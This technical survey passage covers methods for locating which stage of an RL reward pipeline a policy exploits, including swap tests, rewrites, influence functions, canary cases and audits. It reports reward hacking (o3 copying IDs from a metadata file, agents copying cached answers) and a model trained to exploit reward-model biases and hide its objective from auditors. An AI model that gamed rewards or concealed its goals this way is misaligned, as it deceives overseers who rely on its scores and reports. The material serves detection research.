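The first step can catch faults that are obvious in a log but nearly invisible in a score. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that rated code from 1 to 5 while a second model rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then stopped producing ratings, and the parser silently recorded a 3 each time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to the reference than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the system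 kept the empty rubric. A count of parsing failures would have revealed the problem immediately.

Logs also reveal exploits that produce correct outputs. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave agents multi-step computer tasks and applied fixed rules to their command logs and file accesses. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain IDs from a 50-megabyte log, but it found a metadata file that already listed them and copied the list. The answer was right, so only the record of file accesses showed how o3 got it. In a manual check of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs, Thaman found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

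### Rescoring old outputs and training again

A swap test on stored outputs shows which stage this policy exploited, but not whether the repaired pipeline would produce a better policy, because no policy has trained on it yet.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, for example, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against an open reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. Answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer trivia questions correctly, while its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The result held over four runs per setting. Rescoring old outputs with the penalty would have shown only that long answers lose reward.

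Lamparth and colleagues also prove more generally that no score computed on a fixed set of outputs can distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the problem elsewhere or makes answers worse, even if the true quality of every output is known. Two repaired rewards can agree on every output in the set and still differ on the outputs that training would lead to. Telling them apart requires outputs from a policy optimized against the repaired reward, and measurements of features other than the one the repair targeted. They surveyed 30 published repair methods and found none that had been reported with both.

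When one flaw is fixed, the policy can often exploit another. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five high-quality reward models in *One Bias After Another* and found biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence, despite earlier work on all three.

Best-of-N sampling can substitute for retraining and takes less compute, and Lamparth and colleagues accept it as evidence. The engineer samples N answers per prompt from the starting policy, keeps the one that the repaired pipeline scores highest, and checks how the chosen answers differ from the rest. This catches common exploits but usually misses rare ones. With N = 64, an exploit that makes up 0.01% of outputs appears among the samples for only about 0.6% of prompts, though a long training run could still make it common.

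Retraining has the opposite weakness. If the new policy still exploits its reward, the engineer may wrongly conclude that the original policy did not exploit the repaired stage, when the repair worked and the new policy exploits a second flaw. Repeating the swap test on the new policy's outputs would distinguish the two cases.

### A swap test with two stages

Suppose one model writes rubrics and another verifies them, and the average reward rises from 50 to 90 points during training. People grade a sample of the same outputs on the same scale, and their grades rise by only 10 points. The other 30 points are unearned. The engineer rescores the early and late outputs with a better verifier, a better rubric writer, and both:

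| Pipeline | Early outputs | Late outputs | Gain | Fall in gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 90 | 40 | – |
| New verifier | 45 | 67 | 22 | 18 |
| New rubric writer | 48 | 82 | 34 | 6 |
| Both new | 44 | 56 | 12 | 28 |

The engineer should compare gains, not just late scores, because a stricter verifier lowers every score. Here the new verifier lowers the late score by 23 points, but it also lowers the early score by 5, and that 5-point drop is unrelated to what the policy learned.

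Replacing each stage separately removes 24 points in total, while replacing both together removes 28. The extra 4 points are the interaction, the part of the unearned gain that disappears only when both stages change. For example, a vague criterion or a lenient verifier might each be enough to pass an answer that names a topic without explaining it. Fixing only one would then leave the reward in place.

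Shapley values divide the 28 points by averaging each replacement's effect over the two possible orders. The new verifier removes 18 points if it goes in first and 28 − 6 = 22 if it goes in second, so its value is 20. The new rubric writer removes 6 points if it goes in first and 28 − 18 = 10 if it goes in second, so its value is 8. The remaining 2 of the 30 unearned points may come from another stage, a flaw that the replacements share, or measurement error.

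Shapley values alone don't always show which stages need repair. If each swap alone removes the same 20 points, both stages get a value of 10, and repairing either one is enough. If neither swap alone removes any points but the two together remove 20, both values are again 10, but both stages need repair. An engineer should therefore also report how many points each swap removes on its own.

The interaction is also the least certain of these numbers, because it combines all four gains. If each gain has a standard error of 1.5 points and the errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 3 points, and a value of 4 could easily be chance. In practice the errors are correlated because every row scores the same outputs, so resampling the prompts and recomputing the whole table gives a better estimate of the interaction's standard error.

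*Who's the MVP?* (2025) applied the same idea to agents. It replaced the planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules in every combination and computed each module's Shapley value. Combining modules with high values improved performance predictably.

The number of combinations doubles with every stage, so five stages need 32 rescorings. *SkillShapley* (2026), which values the individual steps of an agent's skills, found exact values practical only for skills with few steps. It also warns that removing a middle step from a tightly coupled workflow can make every later step fail. The removed step then gets a large value because later steps need its output, even if that output is poor. Replacing a stage instead of removing it avoids most of this problem.

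### When swapping misleads

Entangled stages can make a good replacement look bad, as in Nushi and colleagues' captioning system. This could happen in a reward pipeline if a new rubric writer produces more precise criteria with several parts, and the old verifier gives full credit to answers that meet only one part. The unearned gain would then rise after the swap, even though the new rubrics are better. Also testing the new writer with a new verifier would reveal this.

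A replacement model may also share the flaw, as gpt-oss-120b did in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Using replacements from several developers reduces this risk. A small set of human grades gives an independent estimate of how much gain the swaps should account for.

The third problem is that the replacement may receive inputs it wasn't built for. Suppose the new verifier reads only the first 4,000 characters, and the policy's answers have grown from 2,000 characters to 6,000. The verifier will mark criteria as unmet when the answers meet them only near the end, so the gain will shrink even if all of it was legitimate. Comparing outputs from early and late in training doesn't help, because only the late ones are too long. To check for this problem, the engineer can run the replacement on long answers that people have judged to be good.

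If the fault is in a connection between stages, as with Google's misdirected penalty, the engineer has to change a stage's input instead of the stage itself. Before looking for a real fault, a developer can test the whole procedure on a flaw planted on purpose.

### Rewriting an output to change one feature

A swap identifies the stage that gave the unearned reward, but not the feature of the output that triggered it. Rewriting outputs to remove one feature, such as self-praise, can identify the feature responsible, but a language model asked to change one thing usually changes others too.

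Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. For an answer that has the feature, a model first removes it and then puts it back. The estimated effect is

average of [R(feature removed, then restored) − R(feature removed)]

where R is the reward. The original answer isn't in the comparison. Both remaining texts have been through the rewriter, so if it tidies up everything it touches, that effect cancels.

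Reber and colleagues tested the double-rewrite method on a question whose answer they knew, whether beginning a film review with a vowel affects its reward. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening, but it also corrected the typos. In one example, the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when the review no longer began with a vowel, and stayed at −5.6 when a second rewrite restored the vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly suggests that it has no effect. Over the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as more typos were added, while the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero.

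For several leading reward models, the measured effect of length was much smaller with this method than with a plain comparison of long and short answers. Some reported length bias may therefore come from other differences between long and short answers. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice for this method costs about $60.

To estimate how self-praise affects the reward, one can have a rewriter remove it from an answer and then restore it, and compare the rewards of the two versions. This works if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and are additive in the reward. Length can break the first condition, because removing self-praise shortens the answer and restoring it lengthens the answer. The estimate then combines the effects of self-praise and length. Replacing the self-praise with neutral text of the same length would separate them.

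To find the exploited stage, an engineer could run both rewrites through the whole pipeline and compare the logs. If the extracted claims are the same but the verifier's verdicts differ, the verifier is responding to the self-praise. The test should use the late policy's own outputs, because removing a feature from answers that have it can have a different effect from adding it to answers that lack it. Even a large effect doesn't prove that the policy exploits the feature. Reber and colleagues note that it's unclear how a reward model's sensitivities carry over to a policy trained on it, and two of CHERRL's policies never exploited their bonuses.

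RATE also requires someone to name the feature first. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to propose features by comparing a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. A rewriter then adds the proposed feature to the low-scoring answer and removes it from the high-scoring one. The proposal passes if the first change raises the reward and the second lowers it. Requiring both results protects against a rewriter that improves every text, because such a rewriter would tend to raise the reward even when removing the feature.

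He and colleagues then trained the model to prefer proposals that pass. For one reward model, this raised the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter explainer from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. The best explainers for two other reward models reached 41% and 45%. More than half of the proposals still failed, so an engineer should test them before treating them as explanations.

Automatic checks can remove some bad rewrites before scoring. *DynaCF* (2026) discards a rewrite if it is empty, is identical to the original, or shares too few words with it. For some kinds of text, it also discards rewrites that change the numbers.

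### Tracing a reward model's flaw to its data

If the swaps point to a reward model, the developer may want to know which preference labels taught it the flaw. Retraining without each label in turn would take far too long. Influence functions estimate the result from gradients, which describe how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change its loss:

influence of comparison i ≈ −g_val · H⁻¹ · g_i

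Here g_i is the gradient of the loss on comparison i, g_val is the gradient on a separate validation set, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that giving comparison i more weight would make the reward model worse on the validation set. For a large model, H is too big to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it.

The validation set determines which problems an influence-function search finds in the training comparisons. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) explains that a validation set in which the concise answer is always better can expose comparisons with a length bias. For an exploited reward model, the developer could pair the policy's exploiting outputs with honest answers to the same prompts and label the honest answers as better. The developer would then start by inspecting the training comparisons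 with the most harmful influence on this set.

There is still little evidence for this use. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) found the method promising for filtering noisy human preference labels, but it needed a lot of compute even for small models. A simpler version, which compares gradients directly, was better at finding helpful comparisons but possibly worse at finding harmful ones, which are the ones that matter here.

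Some flaws don't come from the labels, such as the value biases that Christian and colleagues traced to the pretrained model. A flaw may also come from thousands of comparisons that each contribute very little. The developer can check whether suspicious comparisons caused a flaw by relabeling them, retraining the reward model and rescoring the policy's stored outputs, which takes far fewer resources than retraining the policy.

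### Having a model read the logs

An engineer could also give the logs to a language model and ask which stage is at fault. Zhang and colleagues tested this approach in 2025 on teams of agents, where the task was to find the agent and step that caused a failed run. The best method they tested named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

Current results depend heavily on whether the failures are natural or created by inserting an error. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) train a small ranking model on failures with known causes to learn which words and character patterns distinguish the decisive step from the others in the same log. The model found the exact step in 90.9% of failures with inserted errors. On 218 natural failures, which averaged 27 steps each, it found the exact step 27.1% of the time, compared with 18.8% and 11.0% for the two earlier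 trained methods tested. Part of the gap may come from the amount of training data, since the inserted-error benchmark has 6,257 failures. Even so, success on inserted errors, including CHERRL's, may be a poor predictor of success on natural ones.

Low accuracy may be partly due to how researchers ask for the answer. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, found that models' internal activations often contained enough information to identify the responsible step even when the models' written answers didn't name it. The logs may also be incomplete. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that newer benchmarks include the inputs each step received and that one accepts several defensible answers for the same failure.

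*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* shortlists up to four suspicious steps and then, without rerunning the agents, asks a model whether repairing each one would have made the run succeed. In a reward pipeline, rerunning one stage on a stored output takes only a few model calls, so the engineer can test each suspected stage with an actual swap.

The engineer can also combine diagnoses of many outputs. Suppose the diagnosing model picks the right stage out of four 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. Over 200 outputs, the right stage should get about 80 votes and each of the others about 40. But if the model tends to pick the last stage because that's where the bad score appears, more outputs will make the wrong answer look more certain.

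### Auditing the trained policy

An audit instead works backward from the policy's behavior. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so, then had four teams of people investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a public version from Llama 3.3 70B (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 biases, such as a preference for film recommendations or for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to prefer answers that exploited most of these biases.

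The model also exploited biases that the documents described but the second phase left out. It had evidently learned to do what reward models score highly, not just to repeat a list of habits. This matters for repairs because such a policy might exploit a newly described flaw without first discovering it by trial and error.

After further training to conceal its objective, the model almost never revealed it, even to an automated questioner that knew the biases. Two techniques that had the model write as someone other than the assistant also failed, though they had revealed information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples in the original exercise. Sheshadri and colleagues examined the model's internal activity and found a feature that became active when the model exploited several biases. The feature also responded to ordinary technical text, and they don't know whether it would have led an auditor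 to the objective.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated investigator that uncovered the original model's objective in 13% of attempts. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Tools for interpreting the model's internals and for searching its training data were key. Anthropic used the same model to develop the investigator, so the success rate may be lower on other models.

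*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviors. An investigator that could only chat with the model included the right behavior among its ten final guesses 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, in which a second model wrote many varied texts for the model being tested to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own didn't help the investigator, because it used them too little or couldn't tell the evidence from noise. At these success rates, an audit that finds no hidden behavior is weak evidence that the model has none.

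None of these audits had to locate a faulty stage. In the replication, a classifier rewarded the biases by design. For a real pipeline, an audit would identify the feature to test, and rewriting outputs to add or remove that feature could then show which stage rewards it.

### Cases that no valid answer can pass

Wahi found one useful test by accident. In a set of 47 contract reviews, the answer key for one case required the agent to report the period in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest analysis would do that, so an honest agent could get at most 46 cases right. Some runs got all 47 because the agents had found cached results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers.

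Without the cached files or any tools, the same agent scored 68.1%. Across six sets of cases, the reported score was 100% in every cheating run and between 35.3% and 88.9% in clean runs. Losing the tools may account for some of the drop, since Wahi had to change the instructions to stop agents from repeatedly trying to call tools they no longer had. The results come from single runs with one family of models, but the impossible pass doesn't depend on the size of the drop.

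Wahi now plants such cases deliberately and calls them canaries. Any pass on a canary is suspicious, so it can reveal a leak that nobody has thought of. An investigator then reads the log to find out how the agent passed, and confirms the diagnosis by closing the suspected route and running the agent again. When Thaman removed access to the metadata folder, o3 solved its task legitimately. Across Thaman's benchmark, similar restrictions cut the rate of exploits by 87.7%, or 5.7 percentage points, without reducing task success.

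A developer could make canaries for a reward pipeline by pairing each prompt with the specific criteria from an unrelated one. An answer about warfarin, for example, shouldn't meet any criteria about Roman property law. If such answers start to earn credit during training, the policy has found a way to influence the verifier without supplying the content. The test should exclude general criteria such as "well-organized", because an honest answer can meet them. If 5% of outputs contain the exploit and it works on any criterion, 60 canaries give a 95% chance of catching it. The developer should also keep the canaries out of training, because rewarding an answer that passes one would reinforce the exploit.

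A policy could evade the test by failing canaries on purpose, though Wahi hasn't seen this happen. A more immediate limit is that the test can miss exploits that work only on ordinary cases. In another of Wahi's experiments, the optimizer filled an agent's explanations with terms that the judge scored highly. This raised the agent's pass rate for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the agent any better at finding violations. An unpassable canary would probably have missed this exploit, because the terms helped only with explanations that the judge could plausibly accept.

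The methods differ in the access they require and the faults they can miss:

| Method | What it needs | What it can locate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing training and reference scores | Stored outputs and a reference judge | When the gain becomes unearned, and on which prompts or criteria | Flaws that both judges share |
| Swap test with Shapley values | Logs of every stage and sound replacements | The stages this policy exploited and how they interact | Flaws in the replacements, and flaws only a new policy would exploit |
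| Retraining with one stage changed | At least one new training run | Whether the repair works or another flaw takes over | Which stage the new policy exploits, without another swap test |
| Controlled rewrites | A rewriting model and each stage's output | The feature that a stage rewards | Features nobody proposes or a rewriter can't isolate |
| Influence functions | A reward model's weights, its preference data and a targeted validation set | Labels that taught the flaw | Flaws from the pretrained model, and judges without preference data |
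| Automated failure attribution | Complete logs | Suspects for a swap test | The decisive step in most natural failures |
| Audit of the policy | The trained policy, ideally with its weights and training data | Behaviors the policy has learned | The stage that rewarded them, and many hidden behaviors |
| Unpassable cases | Test cases that no valid answer can pass | Leaked answers, and stages that give credit without valid content | Exploits that work only on ordinary cases |
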